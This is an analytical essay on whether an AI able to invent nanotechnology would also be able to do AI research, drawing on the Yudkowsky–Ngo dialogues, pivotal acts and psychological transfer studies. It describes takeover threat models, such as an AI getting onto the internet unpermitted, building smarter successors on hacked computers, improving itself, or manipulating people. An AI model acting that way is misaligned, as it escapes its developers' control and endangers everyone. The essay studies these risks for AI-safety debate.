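# The argument that competence in science and engineering carries over to AI research

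## The claim and why it matters

According to the argument that competence in science and engineering carries over to AI research, an AI that could invent new materials or molecular machines could also do AI research, because both depend on the same general ability. AI research here means work that makes AI systems more capable, which includes developing new learning algorithms, architectures and training methods, running the experiments and writing the code. If the argument is right, anyone who built an AI that excelled at chemistry would also have built something close to an AI that can do AI research, whether or not they wanted one. The argument is therefore part of the debate about whether people can build advanced AI without losing control of it.

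The best-known defender of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical safety research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to warning people about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky gives the parts of the argument in a long written dialogue of September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with a more hopeful view, and in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a numbered list of reasons for pessimism that MIRI hosts on its site. The argument supports his larger thesis that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI.

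### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky expects dangerous AI to spread. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them, so he supposes that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. A cautious developer who builds only a weak, harmless AI does not prevent this. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

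He therefore thinks somebody has to use an early powerful AI for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. The example is a mild overestimate of the power required, not a proposal. He uses it because the acts he takes seriously are all too politically unacceptable to name.

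The term "pivotal act" is easy to use too broadly. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the term caught on when MIRI released the 2021 conversations, and that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. A machine that could only prove theorems from a list fixed in advance would help mathematics, but it would not qualify because it would not change the contest between AI developers. An AI that built a device to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify, because those researchers would have decades or centuries to work on the safety problem while everyone else had months.

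A weak pivotal act is one that needs only an AI too weak to be dangerous even if its goals are wrong. "Weak" refers to the AI's capability, though people sometimes take it to mean politically mild. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is this a weak pivotal act* explained that the act has to be safe because the AI is weak, so a plan that ends in catastrophe when the AI has bad goals is not a weak one.

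In point 7 of his list, Yudkowsky says that no weak pivotal act exists. He argues that stopping every other developer on Earth takes a great deal of power. People can't do it unaided today, so they would have to rely on an AI to work out things that they are nowhere near working out themselves. He thinks no AI able to do that would be weak enough to be harmless. His support for this is a general argument and a report that people have looked for a counterexample without finding one, which is some way short of a proof. Ngo offered two candidates in the dialogue. One was monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to share a single project without fear of cheating, and the other was evidence of danger so compelling that world leaders would hold development back. Yudkowsky thought the monitoring politically unrealistic, and he classed sufficiently compelling arguments as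 superhuman manipulation, among the worst things to ask of an AI. Ngo suspected that they disagreed about geopolitics as well as about AI, which seems right.

### Why a lopsided AI would be attractive

If a pivotal act requires a powerful AI, the builder still has some choice about which powers to give it. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), sets out the rule that the first advanced AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next ones from destroying the world. It measures danger by the thinking the plan requires of the AI, rather than by how alarming the physical actions look. For example, it treats searching for strategies across every domain at once as more dangerous than searching within one domain. A builder following the principle would have the AI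 search within single domains routinely, but search across all domains only rarely, visibly and with the programmers' permission.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea when Ngo suggested, as a pivotal act, having an AI make faster progress on alignment than humans can. He answered that it would make more sense to do some other pivotal act first. He hoped that humanity, if it survives at all, would do so by running a superintelligence only on engineering nanosystems, or molecular-scale machines. He called that lethally dangerous, but less so than having the AI write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. He guessed that 98 per cent of any alignment solution that worked in practice would be keeping the AI from thinking about unnecessary topics close to dangerous inventions.

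Together, the principle and the ranking describe a very desirable machine, one that is superb at nanotechnology and bad at AI research. For this machine to be safe through weakness, it must lack the ability to do AI research. Yudkowsky allows that one could at least try to design an AI that has the ability but doesn't use it, but its safety would then depend on the design, which could fail.

### The argument in steps

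The argument against the lopsided machine runs as follows.

1. A pivotal act needs new science or engineering, of a kind that people cannot yet produce themselves.
2. Inventing it takes domain-general ability, an ability that serves many fields, as opposed to knowledge or skill that serves one.
3. That ability covers AI research.
4. So an AI able to make the invention could also improve AI systems, itself included.
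5. So such an AI is not safe through weakness.

The need for new science comes directly from Yudkowsky's point 7, and his point 11 gives a reason for the need for general ability. A developer can let a program play millions of games of Go, but a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the AI must cope with problems far from anything it practised on. The extension to AI research rests on an analogy with cars in point 8. Whatever makes a system good at driving red cars will also make it good at driving blue ones, even if no blue car appeared in its training. Yudkowsky argues more generally that the methods training finds most easily for the problems we want an AI to solve also work on problems we would rather it left alone.

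Why improving AI would be dangerous is clear from point 3, where Yudkowsky lists ways for a system to be past the threshold at which a mistake kills everyone. Two of them run through AI research. A system might get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it can hack, or it might improve itself until it can do one of the other things on the list. Those other things include designing lethal nanotechnology, and manipulating people, with no AI research involved. So someone who refuted the argument would not have shown Yudkowsky a safe nanotechnologist. They would have closed one route to disaster, the one by which a limited system stops being limited. (Whether an AI that can do some AI research is thereby dangerous is a further question, and depends partly on which abilities arrive first.)

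The word "covers" is ambiguous. It could mean that the AI can already do AI research with the knowledge it has, or that it could learn to do it once it gets the material. Yudkowsky's car analogy fits the second reading at least as well as the first. In the dialogue, he granted that a red-car driver need never have driven a blue car, but he argued that its skill would be extremely close to blue-car driving if anything ever turned it in that direction. A nanotechnology AI that had never seen machine-learning code might be in the same position, and how reassuring its ignorance was would depend on how hard it was to keep the code away from it.

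### How strong a claim

The step from general ability to AI research relies on transfer, which is improvement in one field that comes from ability or training in another. How much the argument establishes depends on how strong a claim about transfer it makes. In the strongest version, no possible machine could invent nanotechnology and be incapable of AI research. In a more modest version, machines with only one of these abilities may well be possible, but present training methods will produce both together unless somebody does special work to prevent it. Transfer might also be only partial, so that skill at nanotechnology brings some skill at AI research, perhaps a lot and perhaps too little to matter.

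Different evidence bears on each version. A single working counterexample, even a contrived one, would refute the in-principle claim, but it would do little to weaken the default claim, whose defenders already expect that someone with enough time and understanding could engineer exceptions. The relevant evidence for the default claim is how ordinary systems turn out when developers push them towards hard science. If transfer is partial, the conclusion depends on how much competence carries over, since an AI that does AI research like a mediocre student is unlikely to escape its developers' control.

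Some of Yudkowsky's sentences sound like the in-principle claim. Point 8 of the list flatly denies that you can build a system with only the red-car capability. The dialogue shows that he meant the default claim. When Ngo asked whether his model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, he replied that it rules out very little. Given a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, one could write a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. Three days later he returned to the cars. A red-car driver totally incapable of driving blue cars is possible in principle, he said, but the first red-car driver that gradient descent stumbles on is liable to drive blue cars too. (Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, by a long series of small corrections.)

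He then asked whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He meant an AI without superhuman skill at understanding and manipulating people, so his answer applies to AI research only by extension. The extension seems fair because his reasons are not specific to manipulation. He said that the task involves a number of subproblems, that he didn't know how to solve them, and that a specialist is not the easiest nanotechnology-building AI to make. He also said he was not sure he could explain how he knew this.

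Ngo later wrote summaries of the conversation, and Yudkowsky's corrections repeatedly make the same point, that he was not claiming anything was impossible in principle. Yudkowsky changed Ngo's statement that an AI's search for solutions "is so general" to "is by default so general". He replaced the claim that constraining the search would be very hard with a statement that he did not currently see how to do it. Ngo also wrote that Yudkowsky thought no training regime would keep an AI's thinking almost entirely on the engineering problem and off manipulating the people who carry out its plans. Yudkowsky narrowed this to the regimes people would come up with first, in the three months or two years before somebody else destroyed the world. The preface to the 2022 list includes the same proviso.

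So the default claim is the one to test, but it is awkward to test for two reasons. First, it covers only a limited period, so a method for building narrow specialists that took thirty years to find would not count against it. Second, it is about the training methods in use, which change. In 2021 Yudkowsky was thinking of future methods that would grow out of the machine learning of the day, but he doubted that simply enlarging a language model like GPT-3 would lead to the kind of AI he was worried about. Evidence from today's language models is therefore relevant to his claim, but it is not quite the test he would have chosen.

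### Winning by definition

Some descriptions of the AI make the argument trivially true. The classic case is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The inference that it could design better machines is sound because it goes from all intellectual activities to one of them, without claiming that competence in some activities carries over to others.

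Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced a more recent concept with the same property in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to avoid debates over "artificial general intelligence", and he notes that PASTA might be narrower, but it still includes AI research. He describes PASTA systems having ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which then have more ideas. PASTA may also be a collection of systems trained for different roles, in which case the collection could do both chemistry and AI research even though no single system did both. Rob Bensinger's "STEM-level AGI", from *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*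 (2023), is similarly broad, since it has the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning in all the hard sciences.

The open question is whether an AI good enough at one science to invent things in it that people can't must also be good at AI research. If AI research counts as a science, an AI that is good at every science is trivially good at AI research. Whether ability in AI research brings ability in chemistry is a separate question, and answering it wouldn't settle anything about weak pivotal acts.

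A definition can also be chosen so that the argument fails. AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins but does no AI research, so if predicting shapes is enough to make a program "good at biology", the argument is already false. In the dialogue, Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into, say, a computer. Yudkowsky thought the disagreement might depend on the answer. He said that if building nanofactories posed no challenge different in kind from protein folding, people could perhaps build them with AlphaFold 3 as safely as they had used AlphaFold 2, but he did not believe they could.

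## The case that one ability serves all the sciences

The argument that one ability serves all the sciences starts from humans, the only species that does science. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) even though evolution never selected them for either. Yudkowsky reasons the same way, as does Nate Soares, who moderated Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue with Ngo. They usually write about dangerous abilities in general and seldom about AI research in particular, so it takes some work to see how far each argument applies to AI research.

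### What evolution produced

*General intelligence*, an entry on Arbital, where Yudkowsky wrote most of the pages on alignment between 2015 and 2017, compares humans with bees and beavers. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers have an instinct for dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with honeycomb reinforcement inside. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles down. People have gone faster and deeper in metal vehicles, though their ancestors did neither.

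The brain has no region specialized for feats like these. In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He had made the same point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many fields. If every science needed its own ability, evolution would have had to supply one for astrophysics long before anyone could use it. It is much more plausible that our ancestors acquired certain abilities because they helped with hunting, toolmaking or getting along with each other, and that the same abilities turned out to work for the sciences.

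The argument rests on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. People sometimes assume it rests on IQ instead. Psychologists find that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and they sum this up in a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. *General intelligence* treats this as minor evidence. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up rather than whether one pigeon outflies another on every measure.

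The argument applies to AI research as well as it does to astrophysics, because human ancestors evolved without doing either. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) argues that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could work out programming and machine learning for itself, as humanity did.

Developing the sciences took humanity a long time and a great many people, though. Most astrophysicists can't do category theory, and most category theorists have never trained a neural network. Humans demonstrate an ability to learn, meaning that they can become competent in a field when given its material. Even the cleverest people are competent in only some fields at any given time, if competence means being able to do the work with what they already know. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and on the companion page they advise judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather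 than how much it knows.

A more awkward point is that humans got all their sciences as by-products of evolution, while an AI that a company trains on chemistry learns chemistry directly. Evolution shows that a blind process can find a general route to science, but it leaves open whether a direct route could produce an AI that is good only at chemistry. Ngo found the same history encouraging. He said that evolution optimised human brains very little for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, which is closer to what evolution did select for. Yudkowsky granted that this was literally true in some broad sense, but said Ngo would overestimate how far he could push scientific ability without also getting the ability to take over, as long as he didn't know what the two had in common. Whoever is right, Ngo's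 argument doesn't help to separate chemistry from AI research, because evolution optimised brains very little for either.

Ngo had a better objection, based on what he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome is too small to hold what our parents knew, so each of us has to learn it from scratch, and this favours good learners. A neural network has no such limit in training. It can store an enormous amount, and may get by on what it has stored. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck helps explain why humans generalise, and allowed that systems without one might generalise more slowly.

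Evolutionary psychologists disagree about whether the human mind is general at all. John Tooby, a founder of the field, writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that evolution filled our minds with immensely powerful tricks, hacks and heuristics. He and Leda Cosmides thought general-purpose mechanisms inherently weak, because a mechanism that handles many tasks does none of them well. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* disagrees, arguing that although specialised mechanisms are best for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, general ones are powerful tools for problems they didn't. Designing a microscope or a neural network would be a problem of the second kind.

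Yudkowsky can accept much of Tooby's view. *General intelligence* describes the human advantage as some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, without specifying how many. His argument would work even if the advantage consisted of many separate abilities, provided that chemists and AI researchers both use the same ones.

Soares reports in *A central AI alignment problem* that people often answer him by saying that culture is what let humans beat the rest of the ecosystem. Quintin Pope, one of the critics, stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies and only genes reach the next generation, whereas humans pass on what they learn. If this is the main difference, a single human brain is less impressive than a Moon landing suggests. But culture explains how much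 we know better than it explains how many kinds of thing we can learn. A student still needs a brain that can absorb three centuries of accumulated chemistry, and the same student could have learned computer science instead.

### Bensinger's version

Bensinger defines a STEM-level AGI as an AI with the "basic mental machinery" to reason about every hard science as well as people do. He adds that such an AI could be unable to do physics simply because it had never studied it, as is true of many clever people. His definition is therefore about learning ability, and a nanotechnology AI that had never studied machine learning could satisfy it.

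Bensinger admits that "basic mental machinery" is vague. Some people might hold that GPT-4, the leading language model when he was writing in 2023, already had the machinery in some sense, much as the young John von Neumann had a brain that would predictably grow into a great mathematician's. Bensinger disagrees about GPT-4, but for anyone who finds the first definition too vague, he offers another, which counts an AI as STEM-level if it matches smart humans at all the scientific work people do in one particular hard science. As a strong default, he expects that such an AI could generalise to all the other sciences and to anything else that humans can reason about.

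The alternative is more useful because it doesn't settle the question by definition. An AI that matches humans at chemistry might or might not have the machinery for AI research, so Bensinger is making a prediction that could turn out false. But "all the scientific work" is a demanding condition. Chemists write software and train neural networks to estimate the energies of molecules, so an AI that did everything chemists do would already be using machine learning. Using a method is very different from inventing a better one, but the AI would already have encountered some of what AI research involves.

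Bensinger concedes that a narrow system, good at a whole science without the machinery for the others, is probably possible in principle. But he strongly expects people to build general reasoners first, because that is also how evolution produced science. Yudkowsky took the same position in a later conversation with Ngo about a hypothetical chimpanzee specialised for research. Ngo thought that instincts and rules of thumb suited to one field help a great deal, as they do in football or music. Yudkowsky could imagine a superintelligence giving chimpanzees knowledge they weren't bright enough to acquire themselves, but he found it hard to imagine gradient descent producing a creature with a chimpanzee's general intelligence and superhuman ability in new areas of science.

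This argument about the order in which abilities arrive rests on one case, human evolution. Evolution could hardly have produced a specialist in chemistry, since our ancestors did no chemistry for it to select on. AI engineers might build one, because they have chemistry data and a commercial reason to use it.

### Red cars and blue cars

The comparison with cars is meant to explain why ordinary training would find the general solution. *General intelligence* gives a fuller version of the comparison than the dialogue does. Somebody proposes an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things, so that it couldn't hurt anyone if it went wrong. The reply is that this is like asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. An imaginary sceptic objects that the two kinds of car look different, that a specialist in one colour would be more efficient, and that red and blue cars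 go to different places and never meet exactly the same problems.

To drive any blue car, a system has to handle a range of situations that nobody can list beforehand, whatever the exact layout of the road. The range is the same for red cars, even though the sceptic is right that the problems are never identical. A designer who wanted to rule out red cars would have to add something to the system, and if that addition failed, the system would drive red cars perfectly well.

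The argument therefore depends on the breadth of the task, since a narrow solution can be enough for a narrow task. *General intelligence* also caricatures the opposite mistake of thinking that an AI can't play noughts and crosses unless it can do anything a human can. It adds that superhuman Go turned out not to need general AI, contrary to some serious predictions. It describes several seriously held positions between the two extremes, such as the view that an AI could at some point be a superb engineer but still be poor at modelling human psychology. In the entry, the question for any two abilities is whether the distance between them is more like that between driving blue cars and driving red cars, or that between playing noughts and crosses and sorting pictures of cats.

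The comparison with driving red and blue cars is weak as an argument because it gives no general way to tell whether two fields are close. We already know that the cars are close, but the question is whether chemistry and AI research are. In people they are plainly not as close as the cars, because a chemist who moves into machine learning needs a good deal of practice, while a driver needs none when the colour changes.

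Another driving example, from the companion page, fits the sciences better. Alice moves to a new town and memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can get anywhere, avoid the rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even help to design the streets of another town. If both of them move again, Beth will need a new map, but her skill with maps will still be useful. A nanotechnology AI that turned to AI research might likewise start without an overview of the field but have a good idea of how to build one.

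Soares thinks training produces this kind of skill very readily. He argues that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully because they share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every particular fact about what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and two people divide them up. He calls competent thinking an "attractor well", meaning that training tends to arrive at it from many starting points. This is a good reason to expect some shared machinery but a poor reason to expect equal skill, since accountants and physicists both use arithmetic, and knowing arithmetic isn't enough for an accountant to do physics.

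Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go went on to break records in chess, and that the same algorithm did very well at Atari video games. But it had to train separately for each game, and the network trained on Go didn't play chess. A general learning method had produced a specialized network for each game. If science went the same way, a developer with an excellent chemistry AI would have a training method that could also produce an AI researcher, which is worrying in its own way, but the chemistry AI itself would still only do chemistry.

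MIRI's considered view is also milder than the cars suggest. Point 8 of the list on MIRI's site has no exceptions in it. Yet the note of 2025 ranks subjects by how soon they are likely to make an AI dangerous, and AI research, programming and human psychology are among those it expects to do so sooner than medicine. MIRI thinks that developers could possibly push an AI that learned only medicine further before the first warning signs appeared. If medicine and AI research really were two colours of car, leaving one of them out of the training would gain nobody any time. What MIRI insists on is that the gain runs out. The facts of medicine are "shadows cast by a larger world", and an AI that gets better and better at them will sooner or later start reasoning about that world. (How much a developer can do by choosing the training material is a separate subject.)

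### Inventing without practice

Yudkowsky argues in point 11 of his list that it would be too expensive to let a system fail at nanotechnology a million times. A system that invents it therefore can't rely on methods learned by practising that one task, and needs abilities that generalise far beyond the tasks it has practised.

Ngo suggested that people would find clever ways around the shortage of practice, such as training another narrow system to supply the missing simulations. Yudkowsky thought this circular. He said that real tests are expensive and simulation takes an impossible amount of computation, and that a civilisation with too few samples to train the inventor also has too few to train a machine that generates samples. He may well be right about complete nanomachines working in the open air. His argument is weaker for their parts, because chemists can calculate a good deal about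 small molecules from quantum mechanics without making them, and a system could practise on those calculations. The more of the job developers can break into parts like these, the less the inventor has to generalise.

If a lot of generalising remains, though, nothing obvious would make it stop at the edge of a field. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) observes in the journal *Daedalus* that nature does not obey disciplinary boundaries, and that a human body or a solar flare doesn't belong to one science. An AI that has to follow a problem wherever it leads will work across fields. But Ho also wrote, early in 2026, that nobody had yet fulfilled the promise of a model that transfers knowledge across the natural sciences.

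The argument still has a gap, because a system may generalize far beyond its training in one direction but not in another. The laws that govern familiar molecules also govern molecules nobody has made, so an AI that has grasped them can work out a lot of new chemistry. But it can't learn from them how to arrange a neural network so that it learns faster. The novelty argument applies to AI research only if inventing nanotechnology takes more than extending known physics.

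Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would expect the finished theory of nanosystems to contain equations or other abstract concepts that have never existed before. In his view, AlphaFold lacked the machinery to invent or use such concepts. Ngo had proposed that an AI might be able to reason about its effects on the world to a small degree, with the amount depending on its training data. Yudkowsky doubted that a little of the required ability would be enough. He replied that requesting one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be asking for nearly as much as requesting a hundred million, because the hard part is having the underlying facilities at all.

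He allowed one possible exception, an AI that does skilful science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He said in 2021 that he couldn't absolutely rule this out, but that it would surprise him about as much as learning that mathematics at the human frontier was harder than nanotechnology. Such an AI might have very little to carry over into AI research, because its success would come from many patterns specific to the chemistry it had seen.

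### The steps of invention

Ngo asked Yudkowsky what mental steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky answered that the inventor must think outside the box and discard generalisations that governed its earlier answers and even its earlier questions. It must also find new ways to represent its questions, decide which ones it needs to ask, and plan how to answer them. He deliberately kept the list vague, hoping it would be no use to AI developers. Of all his arguments, this one bears most directly on AI research, because one can check whether AI research involves the same steps.

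Designing nanoscale machines and training large neural networks both require discarding old generalisations. A mechanical engineer learns that parts stay where you put them, that weight matters, and that oil stops surfaces from sticking. In a machine a few nanometres across, heat constantly shakes every part, gravity hardly matters, and there is no room for a film of oil, so a design based on the old rules would not work. Students of machine learning used to learn that a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on anything new. Very large neural networks are routinely exceptions. Researchers who held on to the rule kept trying to make do with small models when they would have done better to train the largest they could.

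Both fields also offer many examples of new representations that replace a mass of detail with one useful quantity. A list of the positions of ten thousand atoms doesn't help a designer who wants to know whether a molecular arm can put an atom in the right place. The designer can instead treat the arm as a spring. If its stiffness is *s*, heat makes the tip wander by a typical distance of √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, which is accurate enough to be promising. In machine learning, a list of the millions of numbers inside a network is similarly unhelpful. Researchers learned to plot a model's error against the computing power used to train it, on logarithmic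 axes. The points fall close to a straight line, so researchers can estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it.

Yudkowsky's example of a new concept comes from the steam engine. Ngo had suggested that people could build early engines without much deep theory, and Yudkowsky answered that engines didn't work until engineers understood quantities of heat and how heat flows. Ngo let this pass, perhaps too quickly. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, half a century before Joseph Black worked out the theory of latent heat. They wasted an enormous amount of coal, and later engineers needed the theory to do much better, so Yudkowsky is right about efficient engines. But the first ones owed more to tinkering, and an AI might also make some progress in one field by tinkering, without the ability to form new concepts, which would help it in other fields.

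Choosing the question can matter more than answering it. A chemist can't work directly on "Can we build a molecular factory?" but can work on "Which reactions can a tool carry out at one site without also reacting with the neighbouring atoms?" Yudkowsky gives an example from machine learning, though he uses it to show how long a simple solution can stay hidden. Early neural networks passed their signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sends a correction backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the curve, which is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, leaving aside the network's other multiplications, at most (1/4)¹⁰ of the correction remains, or about a millionth, so the early layers learn almost nothing. The function that replaced the sigmoid, the ReLU, is just max(*x*, 0). Its slope is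 exactly 1 for positive inputs, so it doesn't shrink the correction there. The ReLU is much easier to find by asking what happens to the correction on its way back than by asking which curve best resembles a living neuron.

Planning a test follows the same logic in both fields. In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky described it as a search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. If a molecular device fails, the design may be wrong or the chemists may have assembled it badly, and testing a second device that differs in one linkage can help them decide which. Similarly, an AI researcher trains two networks that differ in one component, using the same data and the same amount of computing, and repeats the comparison from several random starting points in case a result was due to luck. These tests are faster than those in chemistry, since a small network trains in minutes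 and a new molecule can take months to make. An AI that had learned to work with few trials in chemistry would be able to run many more in AI research.

Ngo said that going through the steps made Yudkowsky's position feel more compelling, but he wasn't sure how much of that came from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic". His hesitation seems justified, because good historians and good generals also drop old generalisations and choose their questions with care. Perhaps one ability does serve all these fields, and Yudkowsky would be happy to say so. Or perhaps the descriptions are so broad that they fit quite different mental processes, just as "moving your limbs in a useful order" describes both swimming and playing the piano.

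Another claim Yudkowsky made to Ngo makes it harder to extend the argument to AI research. He thinks that science consists of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that it doesn't work unless you have all the pieces. Suppose he is right, and a nanotechnology AI has every piece that nanotechnology needs. AI research may need one more, perhaps a feel for which results from small networks will hold up in large ones. Without that piece, the AI would have nearly all the machinery for AI research but very little of the skill. Yudkowsky's list of steps gives no way to estimate how long the AI would take to learn the missing piece.

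### Two biases

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments doesn't depend on knowing what the shared abilities are. He told Ngo that people who don't know how thinking works will predictably imagine abilities to be more separate than they are. If Ngo knew how humans prove theorems by reusing their reasoning about chipped handaxes and other people, he said, Ngo would find it more plausible that an AI good at theorems could turn to making handaxes and manipulating people.

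*General intelligence* gives the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. He thinks that a ship's captain and a smith do entirely different work, and that learning to use a spear doesn't teach anyone to use a sword. Then he hears about the cerebellum, which corrects movements as they happen, and the cortex, which may organise small actions into larger plans. All four skills now look to him like uses of the same parts of the brain. We still don't know most of what goes on in the brain, so on this view we should expect further discoveries to make the sciences look more alike, and allow for that now. The reasoning relies on the rule of probability that your confidence today must equal the average of the confidence levels you might have after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. If you expect that average to be higher than your current confidence, you ought to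 raise your confidence now.

Ngo replied that he also felt a bias in the other direction, because we tend to lump human abilities together as long as we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate parts of the brain that serve them, would be much more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

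The agreement weakens the argument more than either of them noted. The rule about averages gives you a reason to move only if you know which way the average will go. Yudkowsky later compared the mind to a watch, whose two hands might seem to move for unconnected reasons until you open the case and find that they share a battery and a timing mechanism. But the clock and the radio in a clock radio share little except the power supply. Opening either device shows how much its parts have in common, but you can't tell before you look.

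Past surprises in AI are mixed evidence too. Many people thought that Go would take something close to general intelligence, and it didn't. GPT-3 suggests the opposite mistake, of treating abilities as more separate than they are, because by Yudkowsky's account it generalised across more subjects with a simpler design than even he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. He fairly gives Go little weight, since the tasks that machines master early will tend to be those that need less depth than people thought, even if most of science does need general ability. But this only weakens the evidence against a shared ability and doesn't show that the sciences depend on one.

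Ngo also described a case where learning more had moved him away from Yudkowsky. He used to be persuaded by the argument that AI would take off suddenly because humans had. After studying how humans diverged from chimpanzees, he attributed part of the human takeoff to a sharp cultural shift that won't recur in AI training. Yudkowsky answered that AIs will have other factors that humans lacked. That is true, but it is also what one would say if nobody could predict the direction of the next correction. *General intelligence* itself warns against relying on this sort of argument, because you can't get empirical data about the world by arguing about people's psychology.

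## The case that expertise stays within its field

A good chemist knows thousands of reactions, recognises hundreds of molecules at sight and remembers which procedures failed last year. On one view of expertise, the chemist is good mostly because of this knowledge, and much less because of general cleverness. If so, an AI that invented nanomachines would mainly be an enormous store of knowledge about nanomachines, and it might be no better at AI research than a great chemist is at heart surgery. Some psychologists and AI researchers defend this view, and psychologists have run experiments on it for more than a century.

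### Training experiments

Schools at the end of the nineteenth century often justified Latin by claiming that it trained the mind generally. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, looked for a similar effect in much narrower skills. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, they had improved a great deal at this task but less at judging other shapes. Accuracy varied even between neighbouring sizes of rectangle. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when the true area was 41, but 3.1 when it was 42. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests before and after to see what else had improved.

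Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves performance at another only where the two have identical elements. If they were right, ability in chemistry helps with AI research only to the extent that the two fields share elements, such as calculus and programming.

People have since promoted memory drills, chess lessons, music lessons and video games with promises like those made for Latin. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled ten meta-analyses of such programmes, each combining the results of many experiments, with about 22,000 participants in all. It measured near transfer, between similar tasks, and far transfer, between dissimilar ones, using *g*, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points,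 a *g* of 0.12 would be just under 2 points.

Some control groups did nothing demanding, so the trained group might have done better merely because its members expected to. An active control group does some other engaging activity, which should remove most of that advantage. Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They got these averages:

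| Training and test | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory training, tested on other memory tasks (near transfer) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Memory training, tested on reasoning, language and similar skills (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All the programmes, tested on dissimilar skills (far transfer) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

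The near transfer is smaller but still present, and the far transfer disappears. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis covering 2,375 children, also reports that gains on memory tests were larger the more closely the test resembled the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

The finding of zero effect has been disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data from Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's later meta-analysis of music lessons and finds a significant effect where they found none. It argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. But it also starts from the premise that far transfer is rare, so the disagreement is about whether music is an exception.

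These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that practising one hard skill improves a general ability that then helps with everything else. But the argument about AI research doesn't depend on that idea. A few weeks of memory drills leave people about as clever as they were before, and they were already clever enough to learn either chemistry or computer science. Sala and colleagues explain people who excel in several fields by saying that they take in knowledge better and faster than most, which is effectively a general ability. People get that ability from evolution before any schooling, while an AI has to get it from training. Training an AI from scratch on chemistry is therefore more like evolution and schooling together than like a course of brain training.

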